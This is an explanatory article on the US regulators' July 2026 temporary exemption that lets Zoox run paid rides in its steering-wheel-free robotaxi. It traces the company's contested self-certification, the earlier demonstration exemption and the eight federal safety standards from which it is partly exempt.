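# The July 2026 federal exemption for Zoox's robotaxi: how it works in law and what its limit of 2,500 vehicles a year means

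## The vehicle, the rule it breaks and the earlier exemption that barred fares

On 30 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that writes and enforces vehicle safety standards, announced a temporary exemption for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The exemption allows Zoox to build and commercially deploy a self-driving passenger car that has no steering wheel or pedals and does not meet parts of eight federal safety standards. It runs from 31 July 2026 through 31 July 2028, according to the notice of grant (NHTSA, 2026), and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In practice, it lets Zoox charge for rides once state and local authorities also agree.

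Officials and reporters have called the exemption a first, which is accurate only with qualifiers. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, describes it as the first exemption under part 555 (the regulation for exemptions that permit commercial use) for an automated vehicle that carries passengers and has no manual driving controls. Zoox's cars had already carried passengers for free for a year under a different exemption, and a competitor, Waymo, already ran a large taxi service using driverless cars with steering wheels.

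### The vehicle

The Zoox robotaxi has four seats (Transport Topics, *NHTSA Exempts Amazon's Steering-Wheel-Free Zoox Robotaxi*), in two rows that face each other (Reuters, *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis*, 2026). Its body is symmetrical, and it can travel with either end in front. It has no driver's position, steering wheel, pedals, mirrors or windshield wipers.

The vehicle drives itself using an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. Zoox (2022) told NHTSA in a sworn statement that the vehicle has overlapping 360-degree coverage from ordinary and infrared cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. All four wheels steer, the doors slide open, and a horseshoe-shaped airbag protects the passengers, who face each other. When the vehicle meets a situation it cannot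 handle, staff at a remote center can advise it, which is called remote assistance. Under the terms NHTSA set in 2025, Zoox could drive the vehicle remotely only for short jobs such as recovering or repositioning it.

The vehicle's classification and ownership both matter for the law. On paper it is a "Zoox sedan". Zoox told NHTSA that it could have classified the vehicle as a multipurpose passenger vehicle but chose passenger car, and that choice determined which standards applied. Zoox does not sell its vehicles. It owns and maintains the fleet and runs the ride service itself. The fleet was still small when the exemption arrived in July 2026, at 105 vehicles according to Reuters.

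### The default rule and who checks it

The rule that the vehicle breaks goes back to the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act). Under the Act, NHTSA issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), numbered rules that new vehicles must meet on matters such as brakes, lamps, glass and crash protection. Section 30112 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code prohibits anyone from selling a new motor vehicle, building one for sale, importing one or introducing one into interstate commerce unless it meets every applicable standard and carries a certification that it does.

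That list is broad enough to cover Zoox, because putting a vehicle into service on public roads can count as introducing it into interstate commerce, even if nobody buys it. This matters because a company that keeps all its cars might argue that it neither sells them nor builds them for sale. Zoox pointed out in 2022 that its vehicle was not for sale.

Congress wrote a few exceptions into the same section, for instance for vehicles at least 25 years old and for vehicles built only for export. Since December 2015, another exception has let a manufacturer put a noncomplying vehicle on the road solely to test or evaluate it, if the manufacturer agrees not to sell it afterwards. Zoox could not use this exception because it is open only to manufacturers that had distributed certified vehicles in the United States before Congress passed it, and Zoox did not certify a vehicle until 2022.

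U.S. vehicle manufacturers certify their own vehicles, a system called self-certification. NHTSA does not approve vehicle types before they are sold, as government offices in some countries do. Under section 30115 of the U.S. Code, the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle complies and fixes a permanent label to it saying so. It may not do this if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. It does not have to send NHTSA any test results, and it may rely on computer simulation or engineering analysis instead of the agency's own test procedures. NHTSA may check the vehicle afterwards, and a finding of noncompliance can lead to a recall. Self-certification explains how a car without a brake pedal could carry a compliance label before the government had examined it.

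A converted ordinary car avoids the ban because it keeps the pedals, mirrors and wipers that the standards require, even if no person ever touches them. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, uses modified versions of road-legal cars. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company's next vehicle would keep human controls because certified cars must have them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025). Zoox has used converted cars too. In 2022 it was testing its ADS in retrofitted Toyota Highlanders on public roads in three states, and it held a California permit to run them in part of Foster City with nobody at the wheel.

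None of the numbered standards yet measures how well an ADS drives. NHTSA's Administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that he expects the agency to develop the first such standards by the end of the Trump administration. Until then, a company needs NHTSA's advance permission for a driverless car without a brake pedal, but not for one with a pedal that nobody uses.

### Zoox certifies its own vehicle

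Zoox showed the vehicle to the public in December 2020. That month, NHTSA published an interpretation of how manufacturers should treat the test procedures in the standards. Zoox and NHTSA would later rely on different parts of it. NHTSA accepted that a manufacturer acting with reasonable care could certify a vehicle even if its design made the agency's exact test impossible to run. It also said that nobody could certify a vehicle without a brake pedal to the braking standard. Zoox disagreed with that second position in a public comment in January 2021.

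In March 2022 NHTSA amended its occupant-protection standards to allow for vehicles without traditional manual controls, so the Zoox vehicle's lack of a steering wheel is not itself a violation. NHTSA warned in the same rule that a vehicle driven only by an automated driving system would probably still need changes to other standards, or an exemption. On 30 June 2022, Zoox attached a label to its vehicle certifying that it met every applicable standard.

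NHTSA responded on 6 September 2022 with its *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, which made twenty numbered requests that the company had to answer under oath. Failing to answer fully or truthfully carried civil penalties of up to $24,423 a day. The agency asked which end of the vehicle was the front and whether it had a driver, which the regulations define as the occupant seated immediately behind the steering control. It also quoted a Twitter post in which Zoox said it had no need of windshield wipers because "Zoox isn't a car", and asked for a photograph of the wiping system. The last substantive request was for a detailed explanation of how the vehicle could comply without an exemption under part 555.

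In its reply of 7 November 2022, Zoox argued that NHTSA should not use a safety standard to dictate a particular design, because the Safety Act defines a standard as a minimum for performance. Where a standard could be read to require specific hardware, Zoox looked at the safety purpose of the requirement and at how NHTSA had treated earlier inventions. It cited, for example, a 1999 letter about a hybrid car whose engine stopped and restarted automatically, which the literal text of the transmission standard did not allow. NHTSA had interpreted the text in light of its purpose and allowed the design until it could rewrite the rule.

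The company also said it had tested compliance with twenty standards using NHTSA's published procedures exactly as written, and with four more using minor adjustments. For another three, it had devised its own way of applying the controls but otherwise followed NHTSA's procedures. It had hired many of the same test laboratories the agency uses.

The testing account is about method, and NHTSA's 2020 interpretation does give manufacturers room there. It helps much less when equipment is absent. The hybrid letter is also a weak precedent, because in that case NHTSA itself interpreted the standards, in answer to a manufacturer. Zoox interpreted them on its own, and its reading on the brake pedal contradicted a position NHTSA had already published.

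### The investigation

NHTSA was not satisfied, and on 3 March 2023 it opened an Audit Query (AQ23001), a type of investigation. At that point the case concerned a single vehicle. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), the agency wanted to know how far the certification depended on test procedures that Zoox had developed by itself, or on Zoox's own decisions that certain standards did not apply.

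In 2024 three NHTSA employees inspected two vehicles at a Zoox facility in Las Vegas. The agency sent Zoox its report in December 2024 but did not publish it. The Washington Post obtained a copy through a records request to California regulators, and its article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in March 2025, is the main public account of the findings. The inspectors listed "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. The missing items included brake pedals, rearview mirrors, windshield wipers and defoggers.

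Zoox replied that this was equipment for human drivers and that its own driving system does not look through the windshield or into a mirror. For most of the list, that is a fair answer about safety but not about legality. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law who studies autonomous vehicles, agreed that the findings did not necessarily make the vehicle unsafe and showed nothing about how well it drove. Zoox's answer is less convincing for the windshields, which the inspectors found were not of the required type, because the glass matters to the people inside during a crash whether a human or a computer is driving. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, called it "a big screwup" and wondered what crash tests might reveal.

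Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Zoox's strategy was to get on the road first and ask forgiveness later. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case, was milder but also critical, calling Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicles instead of seeking an available exemption.

In Zoox's defense, the exemptions for research and demonstration were open in practice only to imported vehicles before 2025, and Zoox builds its cars in the United States. That left the general exemption under part 555, which NHTSA had never granted to an autonomous passenger vehicle. Zoox could apply for one, but it is unclear how long it would have waited or whether it would have succeeded.

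By the spring of 2025, the dispute also threatened Zoox's testing in California. State rules require autonomous vehicles to comply with the federal standards, and Wansley could not see how the state's Department of Motor Vehicles could let testing continue without an NHTSA document exempting the vehicle. The department said only that it knew about the federal review and that the review was still open.

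### The demonstration exemption of August 2025

NHTSA changed its policy on 24 April 2025, announcing that it would consider vehicles built in the United States for exemptions under section 30114(a), which covers research, demonstrations and similar purposes. The statute had never limited these exemptions to imports, but NHTSA had written its regulations only for imported vehicles. Between 2016 and 2024 it used those regulations to exempt 347 imported vehicles with automated driving systems.

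Zoox applied six weeks later with its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), dated 5 June. The company maintained that it had certified the vehicle in good faith on a reasonable reading of the standards, and presented the application as a way to "resolve this matter". It expected to keep its robotaxis on public roads while NHTSA considered the request, and it expected the investigation to end once the agency granted the exemption. It also promised to take no revenue directly from customer fares through its app.

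NHTSA granted the request on 4 August 2025 and closed AQ23001 the same day. By then the investigation covered 64 vehicles, and the exemption applied to all of them except some 2023 models, which Zoox had withdrawn from public roads. The agency cited the exemption as its reason for closing the case, and the closing document contains no final decision on whether the 2022 certification was lawful.

The permission was narrow. In its letter to Zoox, NHTSA (2025) set 28 conditions, three of which affected what the company could do as a business.

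The exemption applied only to vehicles that Zoox had listed individually in an appendix. The company had to ask again before putting another vehicle on the road, even an identical one. It also could operate no more than fifty vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of driving and met with the agency.

Zoox could not use the vehicles to provide transportation "in exchange for revenue-generating fares". NHTSA's examples included fares that Zoox kept and fees that customers might pay through a delivery subscription or as part of the price of delivered goods. The restriction was broader than the company's offer, which concerned only fares paid through its own app.

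Finally, Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied with the federal standards, including the June 2022 label that had started the dispute. It had to add labels inside and outside each vehicle telling passengers that the vehicle was under an exemption, and to tell riders the same thing before they boarded. Zoox never withdrew the reasoning behind the June 2022 label.

The permission also restricted the vehicles to set areas of Foster City, San Francisco and Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. They could use only roads with speed limits of up to 40 miles an hour in Foster City, 25 in San Francisco and 45 in Clark County, and they could not run in heavy rain or fog. NHTSA could change or revoke the permission at its discretion. The permission was due to expire on 4 August 2026, and within fifteen days of that date Zoox would have to prove that it had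 exported the vehicles, destroyed them or taken them off public roads.

### Why fares needed a second exemption

A company could hardly build a taxi business on those terms. To build one, it needed an exemption under the neighboring section of the statute, 30113, which NHTSA carries out through part 555. The agency calls exemptions under section 30113 general exemptions and those under section 30114(a) special exemptions. The comparison below is based on the U.S. Code and NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

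| | Special exemption, section 30114(a) | General exemption, section 30113 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research, investigations, demonstrations, training, competitive racing, show or display | Sale or other commercial deployment of vehicles that do not meet every standard |
| Who may use it | The statute names no class of applicant; before April 2025 NHTSA accepted only imported vehicles | Manufacturers, for foreign or US-built vehicles |
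| What NHTSA must find | Only that the use fits a listed purpose; it then sets the terms it decides are necessary | That the case fits one of four legal grounds, and that an exemption is consistent with the public interest and the Safety Act |
| Procedure | Exchanges between applicant and agency, then a decision by letter | Public notice of the application, public comment, then a published decision with reasons |
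| Commercial use | The statute is silent; NHTSA barred revenue-generating fares in Zoox's case | Permitted |
| Limits in the statute | None on numbers or duration | For the ground Zoox used, 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months and a term of two years |

Whether section 30114(a) allows commercial use is contested. Zoox argued in a footnote to its June 2025 request that the section does not expressly prohibit commercial activity. Two earlier NHTSA documents supported this argument. In a 1995 letter, NHTSA waived its own regulatory ban on leasing exempted vehicles, reasoning that section 30114 places no limits on its exemption authority. In a January 2025 proposed rule on automated vehicles, the agency acknowledged that it could allow some commercial operations under such an exemption if they did not undermine the public purposes for which it issued the exemption.

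Zoox has a good case based on the statute's wording. Congress listed the permitted purposes and left the terms to NHTSA, and a demonstration is still a demonstration when passengers pay a fare. The ban on fares came from a condition in NHTSA's letter, so NHTSA could have written it differently.

The argument is much harder to extend to an ordinary taxi business. The terms of a special exemption must be necessary for one of the listed purposes, and a permanent service with thousands of cars would be difficult to describe as a demonstration. The structure of the Act also supports this reading. Congress gave general exemptions under section 30113 a cap on numbers, a time limit and a public comment period. If a company could run a full commercial fleet under section 30114(a), where none of those apply, it would have little reason to use section 30113.

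In practice, NHTSA has treated noncommercial demonstration and commercial service separately. When it opened special exemptions to US-built vehicles in April 2025, its chief counsel wrote that part 555 allows broader uses, "including commercialization", but requires a more extensive application. The law firm Sidley, in *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), likewise describes Zoox's first exemption as covering noncommercial demonstration and its second as covering commercial service.

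Zoox applied for a general exemption on 22 August 2025, eighteen days after it received the special one. It asked for the exemption to last two years and cover up to 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period. Zoox gave the same reason for the missing brake pedal as it had in 2022, that the vehicle's design rules out a human driver. But it now used that reason to explain why the vehicle could not be certified to the braking standard, according to NHTSA's summary of the application in the Federal Register, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). The general exemption took effect four days before the special one was due to expire.

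## The eight safety standards and what each assumes about a driver

The exemption leaves most of the federal safety standards in force for Zoox's robotaxi. The statute lets NHTSA grant an exemption in whole or in part, as the agency explained in its request for comment (Federal Register, 2026). Zoox asked for relief from only portions of eight standards, and in its summary of the grant NHTSA likewise refers to "certain requirements" in each. Zoox's 2022 account of its testing covered 27 standards. By that count, 19 still apply in full, as do all the requirements in the other eight that NHTSA did not lift.

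Standards numbered in the 100s aim to prevent crashes, and those in the 200s protect people in a crash. Five of the eight are in the 100s: No. 103 (windshield defrosting and defogging), No. 104 (windshield wiping and washing), No. 108 (lamps), No. 111 (rear visibility) and No. 135 (brakes). The other three are No. 201 (impacts with the vehicle's interior), No. 205 (window glass, called glazing in the standards) and No. 208 (occupant crash protection). More come from the 100s because NHTSA's March 2022 rule dealt with occupant protection and left the 100s for later.

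NHTSA's summary lists the standards by number but doesn't identify the paragraphs within them. In the Special Order it sent Zoox in 2022, the agency had already linked its doubts to particular provisions of four of the eight standards. For the other four, the text of the standards and NHTSA's later plans to rewrite them suggest the likely conflict. The provisions NHTSA questioned in 2022 are good evidence of which ones it exempted Zoox from in 2026, though the two lists may not match paragraph for paragraph.

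In its June 2025 letter, Zoox divided the disputed equipment into hand and foot controls and aids to a human driver's sight. These groups cover the brake pedal, turn-signal switch, mirrors, wipers and defroster, but not sun visors or air bag labels, which the rules tie to a seat or a place in the cabin. Window glass fits only partly, because it helps the driver see but also protects the people inside.

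### The brake pedal

Standard No. 135 is the best example of a standard from which a few sentences can be removed and the rest kept. It applies to passenger cars and to multipurpose vehicles with a loaded weight rating of up to 3,500 kilograms, according to eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*. Zoox rates its vehicle at 3,000 kilograms, so the standard would have applied even if the company had classified it as a multipurpose vehicle.

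The main conflict is with paragraph S5.3.1, under which the service brakes (the ones that slow a car in ordinary driving) "shall be activated by means of a foot control". The same paragraph requires an independent control for the parking brake, which may work by hand or foot. In the Zoox, the ADS applies the brakes, and there is no brake pedal.

To get past those words, Zoox cited a precedent in its 2022 reply to NHTSA, a 2016 letter about another standard, No. 114, which contains the phrase "service brake to be depressed". By Zoox's account, NHTSA read the phrase as allowing the vehicle to apply the brake without a driver's foot. This is a closer precedent than the hybrid-car letter because it concerns a brake that a machine applies. Unlike "foot control", however, "depressed" leaves open who or what presses the brake.

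No. 135 does not require a mechanical link between the pedal and the brakes. One of its warning rules covers vehicles that transmit the braking signal electrically, so a manufacturer can already certify a car whose pedal is in effect a switch. The Zoox departs from the standard because its braking signal does not start at a pedal.

Other paragraphs of No. 135 depend on a person in front reading a warning. Paragraph S5.5 requires visual indicators "mounted in front of and in clear view of the driver". They must light up when, for example, the brakes lose fluid pressure, the antilock system has an electrical fault or an electric brake control circuit fails. A car whose brakes are not split into separate subsystems must show the words "STOP—BRAKE FAILURE" in capitals at least 6.4 millimeters high. A vehicle with no driver's position cannot meet these location rules as written, so the waiver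 probably covers S5.5.

Zoox relies on diagnostics and inspections for this job. In an August 2025 letter to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers in the state, Zoox (2025) said that it continually monitors the performance of the vehicle's equipment during operation and inspects the vehicles every day, both manually and automatically. A remote diagnostic message can carry the same information as a warning light, but it doesn't rely on someone in the vehicle to act on it. A passenger in a Zoox could do little about a brake fault beyond asking for help.

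But not every mention of a driver creates a conflict. For worn brake linings, paragraph S5.1.2 lets the manufacturer either warn the driver at the driving position or provide a way to check the wear by eye from outside or underneath the vehicle. Zoox could use the second option without an exemption. Paragraph S5.3.2, which prohibits any control for manually disabling the antilock brakes, is even easier to meet because the vehicle has no manual driving controls.

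Much of the rest of the standard covers the brake hardware. The vehicle must have service brakes that act on all its wheels and adjust automatically for wear. It must also have a friction-type parking brake that stays engaged by mechanical means alone. If the brakes are hydraulic, fluid loss from one compartment of the reservoir must not drain another. No component may break or detach during the tests. None of these requirements depends on a human driver, so Zoox's stated reason for the exemption, that nobody will ever drive the vehicle, does not justify waiving them.

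The standard's central test measures how far the car travels before it stops. Paragraph S7.5 requires a car with cool brakes to stop from 100 kilometers an hour (62 miles an hour) within 70 meters (230 feet). For lower test speeds, the maximum distance in meters is 0.10V + 0.0060V², where V is the speed in kilometers an hour. The first term allows for about 0.36 seconds of travel at the initial speed while the brakes take hold, and the second corresponds to a steady deceleration of about 6.4 meters per second squared. A further test covers only cars that can exceed 125 kilometers an hour. The Zoox's top speed is just below that, at 75 miles an hour (121 kilometers an hour), according to Carrier Management (2026).

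Even this test assumes a foot on a pedal. The standard measures stopping distance from the point where force is applied to the brake control to the point where the vehicle comes to rest, and S7.5 sets a minimum and maximum pedal force. Without a control to press, a tester needs another starting point, such as the moment the ADS sends its command. The choice matters because a car at 100 kilometers an hour covers 2.8 meters in a tenth of a second. Zoox devised its own way of applying the controls for three standards. The public copy of its 2022 reply does not name them, but the brake standard is probably one.

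The same difficulty affects regenerative braking, in which an electric car's motors slow it and recharge the battery. Under S5.1.3, it counts as part of the service brakes only if applying the brake control activates it automatically. The loading rules also assume a conventional cabin. The lightly loaded test adds 180 kilograms, including a driver and instruments, in the "front passenger seat area". A vehicle with two facing rows and no fixed direction of travel has no fixed front row, so someone has to decide which row to use.

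These are problems of method, and NHTSA's 2020 interpretation already gave manufacturers flexibility to solve them. Neither these problems nor the agency's summary of the grant indicates that it relaxed the stopping distances. A separate proposal to rewrite No. 135 would remove the pedal requirement for vehicles that only an ADS can drive, while preserving what NHTSA calls "strict stopping distance standards". The existing requirements apply until such a rule takes effect, as Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* notes.

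Zoox claims to do better than the minimum. In a 2022 letter, it told NHTSA that independent braking and active suspension give the vehicle more braking control and shorter stopping distances, and that backup systems let the vehicle keep operating safely if certain systems become unavailable. The letter's public text gives no distances to support the comparison.

Stopping distance in this sense covers only the last part of an emergency stop, after the brakes receive the command to act. The standard has never measured how long a person takes to notice a hazard and move a foot to the pedal. It also does not measure how long an ADS takes to detect a pedestrian and decide to brake, so the Zoox could pass every test in No. 135 and still brake too late.

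### The turn-signal switch

Standard No. 108 mostly covers lamps and reflectors, but NHTSA's 2022 question to Zoox was about the turn signal switch. Paragraph S9.1.1 requires a turn signal that cancels itself when the steering wheel rotates and that a person can also cancel by hand. Drivers forget that the signal is on, so the wheel turns it off as it returns to center after a corner.

The Zoox has no steering wheel to cancel the turn signal and no driver who might leave it on. Its ADS plans the turn and controls the signal, so software can end the signal when the turn ends. This is probably the easiest of the eight departures to accept, provided that the software works, because other road users see only the lamp. The missing switch does not justify a dimmer turn signal or one in a different place.

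No. 108 also requires a way to switch between low and high beams with a simple movement of the driver's hand or foot. The Zoox conflicts with that provision for the same reason, and NHTSA may have exempted the vehicle from it too.

The rules about headlamps and tail lamps are harder to apply because they depend on which end is the front, and a Zoox can travel with either end in front. In 2022 NHTSA asked Zoox which end was the front and noted that the answer could be critical to numerous provisions. The rules still matter for a vehicle without a steering wheel, because a driver behind it needs to see rear lamps, whichever end is leading.

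### Wipers, defrosters and mirrors

Paragraph S4.1 of Standard No. 104 requires every vehicle to have "a power-driven windshield wiping system", and the standard also requires a washing system. Standard No. 103 requires a system to clear frost and mist from the windshield. Both standards set performance requirements for areas of the glass that depend on where a driver's eyes would be. In a proposal to amend both, NHTSA described this equipment as "intended to provide visibility for a person driving the vehicle".

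An exemption from part of No. 104 therefore has a different effect from one that covers part of No. 135. A vehicle exempt from the brake standard's foot control requirement must still meet a long list of others, but if a vehicle doesn't need wipers, the rules on wiper speed and the area to be wiped have nothing to apply to. The same is true of defrosting. It may be legally accurate to say that the exemption covers "portions" of the wiper and defrosting standards, but little of either still applies in practice.

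Zoox's robotaxi uses sensors instead of a driver's view through the windshield. Zoox said in a letter to California that these sensors reach 200 meters in every direction. The ADS receives the sensor data directly, so a wet or misted windshield does not obstruct its view.

Rain can still interfere with the sensors. In the Twitter post about wipers that NHTSA quoted in 2022, Zoox said that its sensors "must be clear of water and debris to function". No. 104 covers the windshield but not the sensors. No other standard specifies how quickly a robotaxi must clear a dirty camera lens, because none yet covers the performance of an ADS, as NHTSA acknowledged in a passage of the grant notice quoted by Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026).

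That gap makes the operating conditions more important. The 2025 ban on driving in heavy rain or fog, when a human driver would most want wipers and a defogger, provided some of the protection that the equipment standards could not provide for a driverless vehicle.

Standard No. 111 is about what a driver can see to the rear. NHTSA's 2022 questions covered an inside mirror and outside mirrors "of unit magnification", meaning flat ones that show objects at their natural size. They also covered the rearview image, which is the backup camera's picture on a screen. Paragraphs S5.5.1 through S5.5.7 regulate that image, including the area it covers and how soon it appears.

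The Zoox has no mirrors for a driver, and its ADS doesn't need a screen. Its sensors have an advantage over mirrors, which help only when somebody looks at them. But the software also has to recognize a child behind the car, a task that a backup camera leaves to the driver. No. 111 can require a picture of a certain size and quality, but it doesn't test whether the viewer understands the picture.

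A rearview image also doesn't fit well with a vehicle that can leave a parking space with either end first. In 2022 NHTSA asked Zoox whether and when the vehicle could go in reverse, but Zoox's answer is blacked out in the public copy. If the direction of travel always counts as forward, the vehicle might never reverse in the usual sense, but a person standing at the end it moves toward would face the same danger as someone behind a reversing car. Full coverage in both directions addresses that risk better than defining every direction of travel as forward.

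### The windshield glass

In its public reply to the inspection findings, Zoox named only mirrors, windshield wipers, a defroster and a foot-activated brake pedal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Standards Nos. 103, 104, 111 and 135 cover those items. Zoox did not mention the glass, which the inspectors had also questioned.

The stated purposes of Standard No. 205 are to reduce injuries from hitting the glass, to keep windows transparent enough for the driver to see through, and to reduce the chance that a crash throws people out through a window. The standard specifies which types of glass or plastic a manufacturer may use in each part of the vehicle, with special requirements for the windshield.

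Of the three purposes, only transparency depends on a driver. The amount of light passing through the windshield makes little difference to safe driving if an ADS steers by cameras, lidar and radar mounted elsewhere on the vehicle. The other two purposes protect anyone in the cabin. Zoox's passengers sit between two end windows, and either one may be at the front when the vehicle hits something.

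The waiver therefore probably covers the type of glass that the standard requires for a windshield, but the driverless design justifies waiving only part of that requirement. If Zoox had asked only to tint the glass, its sensors would fully substitute for a driver's view through it. Using glass of a different construction requires evidence about what happens when a head strikes it or a passenger is thrown against it. The vehicle's seat belts and horseshoe-shaped air bag may reduce that risk, but they do not replace the glass. Zoox's letter to California lists missing equipment and describes the sensors at some length, but it does not mention the windows.

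NHTSA's press release announcing the exemption, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, lists the standards that the agency has proposed to update or intends to. No. 205 is the only one of Zoox's eight that is not on the list. The release suggests that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once the updates are complete, but Zoox would still need one unless No. 205 or the glass in its robotaxi also changed.

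### Sun visors and air bag labels

Standard No. 201 covers what people hit inside a vehicle during a crash. NHTSA's press release links its planned changes to Nos. 201 and 208 with "sun visors and warning labels", and the exemption probably concerns these too. Sun visors are in an impact standard because they hang near the heads of the people in front. No. 201 requires a visor with energy-absorbing material at each front outer seat.

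The visor requirement is meant to give somebody in front enough shade to see the road and to keep the visor from injuring them. Nobody needs that shade in a vehicle without a driver, and if the visor is removed, there is little reason to apply the injury rule. No substitute is necessary, although passengers may still want shade for comfort.

The same reasoning does not apply to the rest of No. 201, because passengers can still hit the interior, and in a Zoox half of them face backward. An exemption for the visor does not allow Zoox to fit harder surfaces elsewhere.

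Standard No. 208, the best-known crash standard, covers seat belts and air bags and limits the forces that crash-test dummies may experience. It also specifies the content and location of the air bag warning label, a minor requirement by comparison. The label must go on the sun visor, so a vehicle without a visor lacks the required place for it.

The wording of the usual label is also a problem. It warns people never to put a rear-facing child seat in the front and says the back seat is the safest place for children, but in a Zoox, the row at the back on one trip may be at the front on the next. Printing the standard text on a cabin wall would satisfy part of the rule but could mislead parents.

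Zoox appears to have prepared its own version of the label. The government's public docket on the application contains an "airbag label" that the company supplied as an appendix on 28 January 2026, together with an owner's manual. A label suited to the cabin would be a reasonable substitute for one on a visor if it showed passengers where children should sit.

None of this implies that the vehicle is exempt from the crash tests in No. 208. Its horseshoe-shaped air bag is new, but that does not by itself make the vehicle noncompliant. The exemption may cover more than labels, depending on its detailed terms, but the absence of a driver would be a weak reason to relax limits on injuries to passengers.

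### Whether any standard requires a steering wheel

None of the eight standards is about steering, although the steering wheel is the most noticeable thing missing from a Zoox. In a footnote to its June 2025 letter, Zoox stated that NHTSA had already recognized that a driver's seat and at least some manual driving controls were not required. That reading served Zoox's interests, but the 2022 changes to the occupant-protection standards support it. NHTSA never asked Zoox in its Special Order to justify the missing wheel as a separate violation.

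Many federal requirements apply to equipment only if a manufacturer installs it. Standard No. 101, on controls and displays, largely works this way, regulating where a listed control goes and how it is labeled if a vehicle has one. NHTSA asked Zoox about No. 101 in 2022, but that standard is not one of the eight. The brake standard, by contrast, requires a foot control.

In its letter to California, Zoox wrote that the vehicle also lacks a speedometer, a horn in the steering wheel and a mechanism for adjusting the front seat. All three are on California's inspection list for passenger carriers, so Zoox had to ask the state to excuse it from inspecting them. None of them corresponds to one of the eight federal standards, and their absence does not put the vehicle in breach of a federal standard.

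The turn-signal paragraph of Standard No. 108, S9.1.1, comes closest to requiring a steering wheel. Read literally, it calls for a signal that cancels when the wheel rotates, which a car without a wheel cannot have. A strict reader could therefore say that No. 108 indirectly requires a steering wheel. That would be an odd way to establish such a basic requirement, and NHTSA could still waive the turn-signal paragraph without granting an exemption from any rule on steering.

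Press accounts tend to miss this distinction. Carrier Management refers to "required human controls like steering wheels, brake pedals, or mirrors", but no standard requires a steering wheel outright, though the standards do require brake pedals and mirrors. Mirrors are also not controls. InsideEVs says the vehicles lack typically required features "like a steering wheel, brakes, or side mirrors", but the Zoox does have brakes. Without them, it would violate the requirement for service brakes on all wheels, whether or not it had a driver.

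The phrase "exempt from having a steering wheel" is a reasonable description of how Zoox's vehicle looks, but it is a poor guide to the law. Adding a steering wheel would not make the present vehicle legal, because it would still lack a brake pedal, mirrors and wipers. A car with no steering wheel might need very little federal relief if its maker kept the other required equipment and found an acceptable way to handle turn signals.

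### The eight standards compared

| Standard | Requirement at issue | Why a human driver needs it | What the Zoox has instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 103, defrosting and defogging | A system to clear the windshield | To see through frost and mist | Cameras, lidar and radar, which do not depend on a clear windshield |
| No. 104, wiping and washing | Power-driven wipers (S4.1); probably also washers | To see the road in rain or through dirt | The same sensors, which must themselves stay clean |
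| No. 108, lamps | A turn signal that the steering wheel cancels, with a manual control (S9.1.1); possibly the headlamp beam switch | To operate the lamps and avoid leaving a signal on | The ADS controls the signals |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and a rearview image (S5) | To see behind and beside the vehicle | Sensors with 360-degree coverage, which Zoox says reach 200 meters |
| No. 135, brakes | A foot control (S5.3.1); probably also warnings in the driver's view (S5.5) | To apply the brakes and notice a fault | Braking by the ADS, continual diagnostics and daily inspections |
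| No. 201, interior impact | Probably the padded sun visors | Shade for the eyes, without a hard object near the head | No driver needs the shade |
| No. 205, glazing | Probably the type of glass required for a windshield | A clear view; the glass also protects everyone inside | Sensors replace the view but not the protection |
| No. 208, crash protection | Probably the air bag warning label on the sun visor | No driving need; the rule assumes a conventional front seat | Apparently a label of Zoox's own, filed with NHTSA |

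## How a manufacturer applies for an exemption and how Zoox's application went

In its June 2025 letter, Zoox suggested that NHTSA could clear up doubts about driver's seats and manual controls by interpreting its own standards. But Zoox understood the agency to require an exemption, which for paid rides meant a general exemption under part 555.

### The findings NHTSA must make

Congress added this exemption power to the Safety Act in 1968 and restated it in 1972, according to the historical notes in the U.S. Code's *General exemptions*. To grant an exemption, NHTSA must find that the case fits at least one of four grounds. It must also find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the Safety Act, whose purpose is to reduce traffic accidents and the deaths and injuries they cause.

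| Ground | What the manufacturer must show | Limit on numbers | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause it substantial economic hardship, and it has tried in good faith to comply | Open only to manufacturers that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in their latest production year | 3 years |
| New safety feature | The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a feature at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 vehicles sold in the US in any 12 months | 2 years |
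| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test such a vehicle, without unreasonably lowering its safety | 2,500, as above | 2 years |
| Overall safety | Compliance would prevent the sale of a vehicle at least as safe overall as nonexempt vehicles | 2,500, as above | 2 years |

A manufacturer may rely on more than one ground. Zoox relied on overall safety, according to NHTSA's request for comment in the Federal Register. It probably chose that ground because of the drawbacks of the other three.

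Zoox would have had trouble showing financial hardship because it is a subsidiary of Amazon. A hardship exemption lasts a year longer and has no cap of 2,500 vehicles, and Zoox's production is far below the 10,000-vehicle limit for applicants. But the applicant must itemize the cost of complying, file three years of balance sheets and estimate when it will either comply or stop building the vehicles, and Zoox left out the brake pedal on purpose.

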